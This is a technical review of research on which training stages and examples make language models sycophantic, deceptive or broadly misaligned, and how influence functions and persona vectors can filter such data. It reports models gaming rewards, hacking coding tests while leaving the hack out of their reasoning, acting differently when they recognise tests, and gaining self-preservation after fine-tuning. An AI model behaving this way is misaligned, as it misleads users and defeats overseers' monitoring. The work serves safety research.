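On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

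The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Reward is therefore the likely source of the behavior, but OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not describe retraining the model without the ratings-based reward.

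Comparing the new model with the old one could have revealed the problem before release, but OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy. The tests it did run looked good, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

Researchers already had reason to suspect human feedback. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analyzed a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two responses. They described each pair by 23 features, including whether a response matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the choice. The regression was right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. All else equal, people preferred responses that matched the user's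 beliefs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues revisited this in 2026 and found a weaker pattern. In HH-RLHF, which Sharma's group had drawn on, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, so some preference data could well teach harmful flattery.

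A model doesn't always learn the biases in its preference data. Yang and colleagues found that accepted responses in their models' preference data scored higher than rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy, yet preference tuning often didn't make the models more sycophantic.

Training on scores from an LLM judge can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model against rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubrics that emphasized these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to favor sycophancy, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

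In the sycophancy cases, the rewards favored something close to the unwanted behavior. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a stranger case, in which models that learned to reward-hack in the company's production coding environments also became misaligned in unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues explain that the models first learned about the hacks from their prompts or from synthetic documents, and that reinforcement learning then rewarded them for using the hacks.

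Golechha's team, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3 and with GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI. As a control, they ran the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled. This separates the effect of hacking from the effect of further training, and so serves the same purpose for a whole stage as a random-removal baseline does for a set of examples. Many of the models learned to hack, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. In the runs that relied on documents, the most striking case was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that misbehaved in 65% of trials on a test of framing a colleague, but in 12.8% on average across all the tests. The control had also drifted toward misalignment, so it is hard to judge how much hacking contributed.

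The researchers also found that the synthetic documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this effect. Without a checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, they would have attributed the whole increase to the rewards.

Measurements taken during a training stage can strengthen the evidence that a reward caused the behavior. Wang and colleagues tracked deception about tools in a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests. The deception increased over the course of reinforcement learning, while it decreased in a baseline model.

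### Behaviors that pass from one stage to another

Developers reuse model outputs as training data, so the stage at which a behavior appears may not be the one where it began. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained these words with other responses to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for a nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses containing the words.

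The habit also spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. Comparing checkpoints of GPT-5.5 alone might therefore have led OpenAI to blame SFT for a habit that began with a reward given to an earlier model. Similarly, the sycophancy of the open models that Yang and colleagues tested may have begun in another company's preference data, because much of the models' SFT data came from frontier models that had already gone through preference tuning.

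A behavior can also appear at one stage and fade at the next. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes models trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave either well or badly. The two kinds of document had opposite effects on the models' answers to multiple-choice questions resembling the training scenarios. After the models learned to reason through problems, however, they showed no consistent difference on more realistic chat and agent tests. A developer should therefore check that a jump in a behavior persists in the final model before searching for its cause in the stage where it appeared.

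### The difficulty with deception

Checkpoint comparison depends on a judge that can recognize the behavior, and deception is often impossible to recognize from one response. A false answer looks the same whether the model lacked the right information or had it and misled the user. Anthropic raises a similar question in its audits about models that comply with harmful requests, since a model may have missed the harm or recognized it and complied anyway.

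One way to avoid this problem is to compare several responses. SycEval does this for sycophancy by recording the model's answer before applying any pressure. A deception test could ask for the same fact with and without an incentive to lie, and count the cases where the model answers falsely only when it has the incentive.

Another way is to read the model's written reasoning. For one of its deception tests, OpenAI selects ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deceptive replies, generates a new reply to each, and has another model check the reasoning for deception. But a model fresh from pretraining does not produce comparable reasoning, so researchers can't apply this test in the same way at every stage. The reasoning can also omit relevant behavior. Golechha and colleagues trained models with a penalty for moving too far from their starting point, and found that a high penalty made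 a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more likely to hack without mentioning the hack in its reasoning. A judge reading that reasoning could report less deception even though the behavior had not improved.

Later checkpoints may also be better at recognizing tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes one. An apparent drop in deception at some stage could therefore be a rise in test awareness. Google DeepMind measured awareness separately in its dilemmas, but a judge can detect only the awareness that a model reveals. Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model never mentioned a test, and still could not rule out subtler forms of awareness.

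## Ranking training examples by their gradients

Once developers know which training stage produced a behavior, they can rank the examples from that stage. Gradient methods do this by computing one gradient for the behavior and one for each training example, then comparing them. These methods are harder to apply to emergent misalignment because a judge has to decide whether an answer is misaligned, and the judge's verdict has no gradient.

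### Turning a judge's scores into a gradient

An influence function needs a target behavior that varies smoothly with the model's weights. The model's average score over all the answers it might give varies this way, because changing the weights changes the probability of each answer. Researchers can estimate the gradient of this average from a sample of answers. The score of a single finished answer doesn't meet the requirement, because its text stays the same when the weights change.

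Paulo and colleagues asked a misaligned model 44 questions, ten times each. The questions covered everyday advice, dangerous situations such as a pan of burning oil, and the model's worldview. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, scored each answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned). They centered the scores by subtracting each question's average. They then took the gradient of each answer's log-probability, which is the direction of change in the model's weights that makes the answer more likely, multiplied it by the answer's centered score, and added up the results.

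If three answers to one question score 0, 6 and 9, each answer's weight is its score minus the mean of 5, which gives −5, +1 and +4. Moving the model's parameters along the combined gradient makes the worst answer less likely, the middle one slightly more likely and the best one much more likely. The opposite direction leads toward misalignment, and the training examples that push the model in that direction rank highest.

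The contrast between good and bad answers matters because all three answers have a lot in common, such as being in English and responding to the question. If c is the part that their gradients share, the centered weights cancel it: −5c + c + 4c = 0. The raw scores would leave 15c, and the ranking might then favor examples that teach the model to write any kind of answer. The raw scores would also give the worst answer a weight of zero, so the target would contain nothing about the behavior under investigation.

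However, if all ten answers to a question are equally bad, centering sets their weights to zero and the question contributes nothing. The method therefore works only on questions where the model behaves better in some answers than in others.

### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

Computing an influence score from these gradients also requires the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, which is far too large to store. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the problem manageable. As Grosse and colleagues explain, it starts from the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which is related to H but never has negative curvature, so it still makes sense when training stops before reaching a minimum. EK-FAC then simplifies this matrix in several steps.

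1. Treat each layer of the network separately, ignoring interactions between weights in different layers.
2. Describe each layer with two small matrices. The gradient for a weight is the activation entering it multiplied by the gradient at its output. One matrix, A, records how the incoming activations vary together, and the other, S, does the same for the output gradients. If the two are independent, the layer's curvature is the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S.
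3. Compute the eigenvectors of A and S. Together they give a set of perpendicular directions for the layer's weights.
4. Measure the curvature along each direction again, using the average squared gradient along it. This is the eigenvalue correction.
5. Rotate the behavior's gradient into these directions, divide each component by its curvature plus a small constant λ, and rotate the result back.

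Most of the saving comes from the second step. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while A and S have about 17 million each. The constant λ, called damping, keeps directions with almost no curvature from dominating the result. If two directions have curvatures of 99 and 0 and λ is 1, the method divides by 100 and 1 instead of 99 and 0.

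Researchers apply the inverse in the fifth step only once, to the behavior's gradient, and then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient. This takes far less computation than applying the inverse to each of thousands of training gradients.

EK-FAC still makes errors. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) points out that the eigenvalue correction fixes the curvature along each direction but doesn't change the directions. Those directions are wrong if the layer's true curvature does not split neatly into an input part and an output part. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that the correction does improve influence estimates. It also describes a newer method that beats EK-FAC, by a particularly large margin on an image classifier.

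In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured how well several methods predict the effects of retraining a model on altered data. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on altered data, and compared the predicted and actual effects on 50 test passages. The rank correlation was only 0.257 for EK-FAC, compared with 0.387 for SOURCE and 0.983 for MAGIC. MAGIC differentiates through every step of the training run, and SOURCE approximates this from a few checkpoints.

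MAGIC is more accurate because it follows the actual training run, but researchers have to carry out that run themselves and save its intermediate states. It also takes more computation. Quirke and colleagues recommend that developers use the method closest to exact differentiation that their computing resources allow, and consider exact differentiation the best choice for ambitious safety filtering.

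EK-FAC may still be useful for filtering despite a low correlation. Deleting a fifth of 5,900 examples means choosing 1,180 with high scores, and many of the errors in their individual scores may cancel out. A retraining test would show whether enough of them do.

### Leaving out the curvature

Paulo and colleagues also tried a method that needs no Hessian. It scores each training example by the cosine of the angle between the direction in which the example pushes the weights and the direction that increases misalignment.

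A plain dot product depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction. Suppose the misalignment direction is (1, 0), and two training examples push the weights by (3, 4) and (1, 0). The dot products are 3 and 1, which ranks the first example higher even though most of its push is perpendicular to the misalignment direction. The cosines are 0.6 and 1, which ranks the second higher. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that dot products favored short examples and selected worse training data, because a response's gradient is an average over its tokens and tends to be larger for short responses. But the cosine discards useful information, since an example that barely moves the weights can score as high as one that moves them a lot.

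Two shortcuts reduce the number of entries in each gradient. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned their models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so they needed gradients only for the added matrices. They then compressed these gradients by random projection. The simplest form of random projection multiplies each entry of a gradient by 1 or -1 at random and adds up the results, then repeats this with new random signs to produce a short list of sums.

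Random projection works because it roughly preserves dot products. If r is a list of random signs and x and y are two gradients, then (r·x)(r·y) equals x·y on average, because the signs leave the products of matching entries unchanged and make the products of different entries average to zero. Averaging over many lists of signs gives a close estimate of x·y. Xia and colleagues reduced each gradient to 8,192 numbers in this way.

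In Paulo and colleagues' retraining tests, EK-FAC did only slightly better than the gradient cosine, so they used the cosine, which is much faster, to compare different models.

### Retraining on bad advice

The main experiments used three datasets from Wang and colleagues, containing wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education. Each had 6,000 examples, of which Paulo and colleagues used 5,900 for training. They fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 3, and more than 95% of the model's answers were aligned before this fine-tuning. They trained on each filtered dataset 12 times, combining four sets of starting values with three orderings of the data.

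The table shows the results of removing 20% of the career advice. WildGuard, included for comparison, is a classifier for harmful requests and responses.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | about 47% |

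Some of the bad advice contributed more than the rest, since removing the most influential fifth and removing the least influential fifth gave results almost 15 percentage points apart. The results barely changed when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant, so shorter training does not explain the difference. Ranking the examples by length or by the model's loss on them had little predictive value.

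Removing the least influential examples made the model worse, probably because they had been diluting the others. But a model trained only on a low-ranked 5% of the data still gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with up to 60% for a high-ranked 5%. In runs that used only 1% of the data, about 59 examples repeated to match the full training run, the top-ranked examples produced most of the original misalignment and the bottom-ranked ones hardly any.

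Because these tests cover the extremes of the ranking, Paulo and colleagues also checked the middle. They sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal bins and trained a separate set of models on each bin. The misalignment rate generally rose with predicted influence, though not at every step, so the ranking is informative across the whole dataset. Compared with training on a random tenth, the rate was about 20 points higher for the top bin and 20 points lower for the bottom one.

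The two experiments also show why a good ranking may not lead to a good fix. The top and bottom bins differ by about 40 points, yet deleting the top two bins lowers the misalignment rate by only five points, because the remaining examples are enough to misalign the model. This is a favorable case because the experiments use one small dataset full of bad advice. On the everyday assistant habits that Rosser and Lee studied, EK-FAC usually did no better than random deletion.

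Part of the difference in misalignment comes from how well the models learned to give bad career advice. When asked about careers, models trained on the full dataset gave bad advice about 95% of the time, while those trained on the least influential fifth did so slightly less than 80% of the time. Some low-ranked examples may therefore cause less misalignment because models learn the narrow task less well from them.

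### Comparison with a harmfulness classifier

Computing gradients is worthwhile only if it works better than using a classifier to find examples that look harmful. WildGuard labeled all the bad advice as unsafe, so its labels could not rank the examples. Paulo and colleagues instead used the probabilities behind the labels, which were somewhat useful. In the ten-bin test, the misalignment rate also tracked WildGuard's ranking, but usually less steeply than it tracked the influence ranking. The researchers note that nobody had calibrated WildGuard for this purpose and that a different harmfulness score might work better.

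They then trained models on a mixture of equal parts good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one) of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing EK-FAC's top 20% lowered misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's, despite eliminating fewer bad examples, because the examples EK-FAC ranked highest contributed more to the misalignment.

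The advantage was small, however, and the two methods were about equally useful on the mixture. Training on only the 20% of examples that either method ranked lowest produced no misalignment. When a dataset contains both good and bad examples, most of the benefit comes from telling them apart, which a classifier can do without computing gradients. Attribution is more useful when every example is bad and the developer wants to know which are worst. Kowal and colleagues also found that some misaligned examples had more effect than others in datasets that were half harmless.

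### Rankings from other models

Ranking examples with a small model and reusing the ranking for a large one would save a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues had some success with this when choosing data to improve a model's skills. Data they selected with a small model also helped larger models and models from other families.

Paulo and colleagues tested whether the same holds for misalignment in ten more models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. All ten became misaligned after training on the bad advice. For each model, removing the most influential fifth of the training examples, based on that model's own ranking, left it less misaligned than removing the least influential fifth.

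The rankings differed between models. For car advice, the correlations between most models' scores were 0.3 to 0.6, but for career and education advice some were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement.

In retraining tests, filtering Olmo's data with other models' rankings usually helped somewhat, but Olmo's own ranking generally worked best. The same pattern held for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Models from the same family were not clearly better substitutes, and rankings could transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the opposite direction. Another model's ranking may be good enough for a first look, but a developer who wants the strongest effect should compute one on the model that needs fixing.

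### What the most influential examples have in common

Many of the top-ranked examples of career advice are absurd. One tells a paralegal who wants to move into software development to learn outdated languages like COBOL or get a certificate in typewriting. Another suggests explaining a three-year career break as undercover work for an intelligence agency, and adds that Seattle prohibits networking meetups. The bottom-ranked examples tend to be merely unhelpful. One recommends beginner's Excel to an experienced business analyst who wants a rigorous course in risk analysis, and another recommends an introductory course on project management to a software engineer with 14 years' experience.

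This suggests that influence depends on how blatantly wrong the advice is. Paulo and colleagues tested this by having an LLM judge rate the examples for wrongness, potential for harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence. But selecting training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence did.

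The most important property could be one that the judge did not rate, or a combination of several. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation. Without a readable rule, it is hard for a developer to turn the ranking into guidelines for collecting better data. The scores also treat each example separately, so they would not reveal two kinds of example that do more harm together than apart.

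### How the structure of the data affects the spread

Some of the differences may come from the kind of task an example teaches. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) wrote misaligned training data covering three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They fine-tuned a separate model on 4,100 examples of each of the 12 combinations and tested each model on all 12. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

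Misalignment spread more easily to other subjects than to other tasks. A model trained on bad medical tutoring, for example, was more likely to misbehave as a sports tutor than as a critic of medical writing. The training task also affected how often models gave misaligned answers overall. Averaged over all 12 tests, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave misaligned answers 62.7% of the time after training on bad tutoring, 52.3% after bad advice, 46.7% after bad critiques and 24.2% after bad summaries. The training subject made little difference, with averages between 45.5% and 47.9%.

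The questions that define the target behavior should therefore cover different tasks as well as different subjects. Paulo and colleagues found that a ranking based on one of their three groups of questions worked almost as well on the other two, but none of those groups asked the model to summarize or critique a text. A developer who uses only requests for advice could underrate the examples that cause bad summaries. The model's activations may help in choosing the questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report that the overlap between a model's activations on training prompts and test prompts, measured before the harmful fine-tuning, helped explain where misalignment appeared.

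Askin and colleagues had a judge rate how much room each prompt leaves for an answer that is both coherent and harmful, and found that prompts with more room generally produced more misaligned answers. A question about a risky investment, for example, leaves much more room than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics.

To control what a model had learned before fine-tuning, the researchers also trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, such as the first or last item in a sequence, and the researchers arbitrarily called one misaligned. They then fine-tuned a model for ten steps on the misaligned answers for one task in one domain. The share of misaligned answers on that task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one almost unrelated to the training domain. On another task with a different rule, the share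 hardly changed.

Misalignment spread further across domains when the model had learned the task well beforehand. For the hardest task, raising the misaligned answers' share of the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100% also roughly doubled the spread, from about 7% to 15%, while for the easiest task it stayed between 15% and 18%. The researchers have not confirmed this effect in natural language. If it occurs there, the influence of a fine-tuning example depends partly on what the model saw in pretraining, which might help explain why rankings differ between models.

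Askin and colleagues also trained Llama models on answers written by misaligned copies of the same model. One set contained about 1,200 answers to everyday prompts, after a judge had removed any that looked misaligned. Models trained on this set still gave misaligned answers to 57.6% of the test questions, compared with 6.7% for the original model. When the training set was instead 7,500 answers to mathematics problems, the rate was only 25.6%. The choice of prompts therefore mattered more than the number of examples.

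## Ranking training examples by persona directions and probes

Gradient rankings take a lot of computation and require a model that has already learned to misbehave. An alternative that takes less computation is to run each training example through the original model and record the activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. If researchers know which direction in those activations is associated with a trait such as sycophancy, they can rank the examples before any fine-tuning by how far their activations lie along that direction.

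### Building a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Building one takes five steps, as Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*.

1. Write two contrasting instructions, one that calls for the trait and one that calls for its opposite, such as "evil" and "harmless".
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both instructions. One question asks what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash, and an evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.
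3. Have an LLM judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and discard answers that score too low on either.
4. At one layer of the model, average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for the two instructions.
5. Subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers have in common. The result is a kind of probe, a linear tool for reading a property from a model's activations. Lambert explains in *Lecture 13* of his course on training language models that researchers need only a plain description of the trait to start, because a language model can write the contrasting prompts.

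A direction can separate two sets of answers without affecting what the model writes. Researchers therefore test it by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model generates text. When Moskvoretskii's group steered the base Olmo 3 toward evil, its average evil score rose from 1.6 to between 11 and 15, depending on how they built the vector. Yang and colleagues got mixed results when they steered three finished models toward sycophancy on 20 open-ended prompts. The scores of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 rose by more than 20 points out of 100, but Olmo 3's rose by only 0.8, well within the margin of error. Steering Olmo 3 in the opposite direction did make it less sycophantic.

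Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from Olmo 3 after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and these vectors still steered the finished model. Because the vectors exist before fine-tuning, a developer can use them to evaluate fine-tuning data before training on it.

### Predicting a trait from the data

Runjin Chen's group studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination (confident fabrication). According to the summary in *Knowingly Wrong* by Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), the group found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's persona vector and how strongly the model then expressed that trait. The group proposed measuring training data against the same vectors to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. It also found that training on invalid math solutions made a model more evil, although the solutions contained nothing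 malicious.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that these traits carry over from the data to the model. They fine-tuned two models on answers to questions about health, careers and cars, which they had generated under an instruction to be evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. A model trained on one subject showed the same trait on the others, although evil came through less strongly than the other two.

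Su's group also found that training on evil answers caused much more misalignment than training on incorrect advice, which caused almost none. Their definition of misalignment was narrow, covering only clear intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Paulo and colleagues used a broader definition and found plenty of misalignment after training on bad advice. Still, the difference between evil and incorrect answers in Su's results suggests that the character an answer displays can matter more than its errors, which is a reason to rank examples by trait.

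### Two cheap scores

There are two simple ways to turn a persona vector v into a score for a training example. Both use a, the average activation over the tokens of a response.

vector filter = v · a(training response)

projection difference = v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]

The second score, the projection difference, compares the training response with the model's own response to the same prompt. Suppose a layer has only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). The training response has activations (2, 1) and the model's own response has (1, 1). The vector filter gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The difference between the responses is (1, 0), so the projection difference is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6.

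If the model already answers the way the training response does, its own activations are also (2, 1). The vector filter still gives 2.0, but the projection difference falls to 0. The 0 is more sensible, since training a model on an answer it would give anyway should change it little. But computing the projection difference requires the model to write a response to every prompt in the dataset.

Yang's group used a variant of the vector filter that subtracts the average activation over a sample of all the model's training data. This shifts every score equally, so the ranking doesn't change, but an average training example now scores zero. They did not use the cosine because it would favor short examples with small activations, regardless of their content.

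### Concept Influence

These scores measure resemblance to a trait, whereas an influence function estimates what training on an example would do. Kowal and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method they call Concept Influence. It keeps the influence-function formula but changes the target behavior φ to the activation of a chosen direction, v · a(x), where x is a test prompt and response:

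influence = −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Attribution usually targets the probability of a particular response, including its incidental wording. In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws in passing. To compare ordinary influence with Concept Influence, Kowal's group sorted the training data with a sparse autoencoder, which decomposes activations into many directions, called features, that are often interpretable. The features ranked highest by ordinary influence concerned legal terms, tax relief and food, while those ranked highest by Concept Influence concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

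The ordinary influence functions in this comparison used only the single most evil response or the five most evil responses as their target. Paulo and colleagues contrasted good and bad answers to the same question, which cancels much of the shared wording. Concept Influence might therefore have a smaller advantage over that stronger baseline.

### How the cheap scores follow from Concept Influence

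Kowal's group also showed that the two cheap scores are rough approximations of Concept Influence. The argument has five steps.

1. Split the gradients at the layer where v was measured. Let J be the matrix of how fast each activation there changes with each weight, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to those activations. By the chain rule, ∇ℓ becomes J(train)ᵀ g and the gradient of the target becomes J(test)ᵀ v.
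2. Replace the curvature H with the identity matrix, which leaves −vᵀ J(test) J(train)ᵀ g. Call the product of the two J matrices M, so that the score is −vᵀ M g.
3. Replace M with the identity as well. The score is now −v · g.
4. The vector −g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more likely. Replace it with the difference between the activations of the training response and those of the model's own response. This gives the projection difference.
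5. Leave out the model's own response. This gives the vector filter.

Each replacement discards information. Without H, the score ignores how strongly the rest of the data constrains different changes to the weights. The substitution in the fourth step is plausible, but the two vectors are not guaranteed to point the same way.

Losing M probably matters most. This matrix describes how a weight change caused by the training example affects the activations on the test prompt. In the example above, the difference of (1, 0) gives a score of 0.6 when M is the identity. If only a tenth of the effect reached the test prompt, M would be 0.1 times the identity and the score would be 0.06, but the simplified score would still be 0.6. The simplified score doesn't depend on the test prompt, so an example gets the same score whether the developer is worried about medical advice or computer code.

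### Filtering experiments on half-bad datasets

Kowal's group compared the four methods on datasets of opinions, medical advice, code and grade-school mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the rest contained extreme opinions, dangerous advice, security holes or wrong solutions. The group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA and ranked the examples by their contribution to evil or sycophancy. They then retrained the models on filtered data and used an LLM judge to score the results.

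Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait, and training on only the highest-ranked examples raised it. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset and was the best of the four methods at changing how evil Qwen became. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on the opinion and medical-advice datasets. The researchers suspect this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting the model's own response helped, as in the worked example.

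In their summary of the work, Kowal and colleagues report that training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1%, while training on a small, highly ranked subset produced about 10%. A developer who tested only a model trained on the full dataset could easily have judged the data harmless. Part of the increase may come from leaving out secure code that diluted the bad examples. But on other datasets too, training on the highest-ranked 10–20% of the data could make a model much more evil than training on the full mixture did.

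The low-compute scores did worst on the flawed mathematics. One problem asks how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The bad solution doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets 144. Nothing in this solution resembles cruelty, and unsurprisingly the vector filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples. The projection difference was also less reliable here than the gradient methods.

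However, the methods that don't use gradients are much faster. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time to compute the inverse Hessian that the gradient methods also need.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |

At these speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter and 13 or 14 days with Concept Influence. A developer could run the vector filter on a large dataset and then apply a gradient method to the examples it keeps. But this would work only if the harmful examples resemble the trait, since the filter would otherwise discard them.

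The choice of target strongly affects the ranking. On three of the four datasets, scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, although both methods use gradients and curvature. Concept Influence generally agreed more closely with the two low-compute scores, which use the same vector.

### A test on real assistant data

Kowal's group also tried the methods on OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. About 2–3% of the conversations are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67. It also raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to about 2.3.

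They then trained on only the examples that each method ranked as least evil. The vector filter gave the best result. When trained on 5% of the data, the model kept the MT-Bench score of 67 and had an evil score of 0.8. This filter was the simplest method, and it probably did well because toxicity is visible in the text of a conversation, so resemblance to the trait is a good way to identify toxic examples.

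This is encouraging for a developer with a large and mostly harmless dataset, but the gain is about 1.5 points on a scale of 100, and the ranking may not explain all of it. The evil score generally rose with the amount of training data, so training on a random 5% might also have produced a low score. The high capability score also suggests that much of the dataset was redundant.

### Harmful data that the scores misjudge

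Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that a persona vector can detect a problem in a dataset without showing how much harm training on that dataset will do. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless-looking falsehoods about twelve facts, such as the claim that Britain voted to remain in the European Union. For each fact, they used a model to generate two sets of answers. For the first set, they instructed the model to base its answers on the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning.

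The answers written under orders to state a falsehood caused more misalignment for all twelve facts on one set of test questions and for eleven on another. Yet the two kinds of false answer scored similarly on eight persona vectors, including evil. Both scored higher than true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the vectors detected the falsehood. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.25% of the examples in any false dataset. Only the sycophancy vector consistently separated the two kinds of false answer, and the researchers suspect it was picking up the compliant tone of answers written under orders.

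The difference in harm seems to depend on whether the model accepts the false claim. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a separate truthfulness probe after fine-tuning and found more misalignment in models that still represented the true fact while stating the false one. Among models trained on the answers written under orders, the correlation was 0.96. A developer can measure this only after training.

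Scores from different subjects are also hard to compare. In another experiment, the same researchers made answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports progressively more wrong. Within each subject, the data's dishonesty score generally rose as the answers got worse. But across all 20 datasets, that score's correlation with the resulting misalignment was only 0.05. The Machiavellianism score's correlation was 0.78, so a developer would have needed to know in advance which trait to measure.

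A dataset can also strengthen traits that it doesn't display. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three models on 50 demonstrations of each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. Teaching cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and teaching them to claim sentience increased self-preservation. A filter for evil might easily let such data through. Some changes appeared whichever trait the researchers taught, so a shift along a persona vector can come partly from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on neutral examples would show how large that part is.

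The training method may matter too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Drake and Eberstadt in which LoRA training on insecure code used a misaligned persona in a 32-billion-parameter model, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. A score computed from the original model is the same for both methods. Kowal's and Villegas-Suarez's groups both used LoRA, so their results may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

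A language model can also predict misalignment by reading the data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an LLM inspect each dataset and rate how strongly it would push a model toward each of 16 failures, such as deception. They combined these ratings with the model's existing tendencies and with how often each failure had followed earlier fine-tuning. On models and datasets not used to develop the method, the forecasts had an AUC of 0.801, where 0.5 is chance. Frontier models that predicted the failures directly scored no better than 0.653. Checking many failures at once reduces the dependence on a single suspected trait, but the researchers still wrote the list in advance.

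### The risk of circularity

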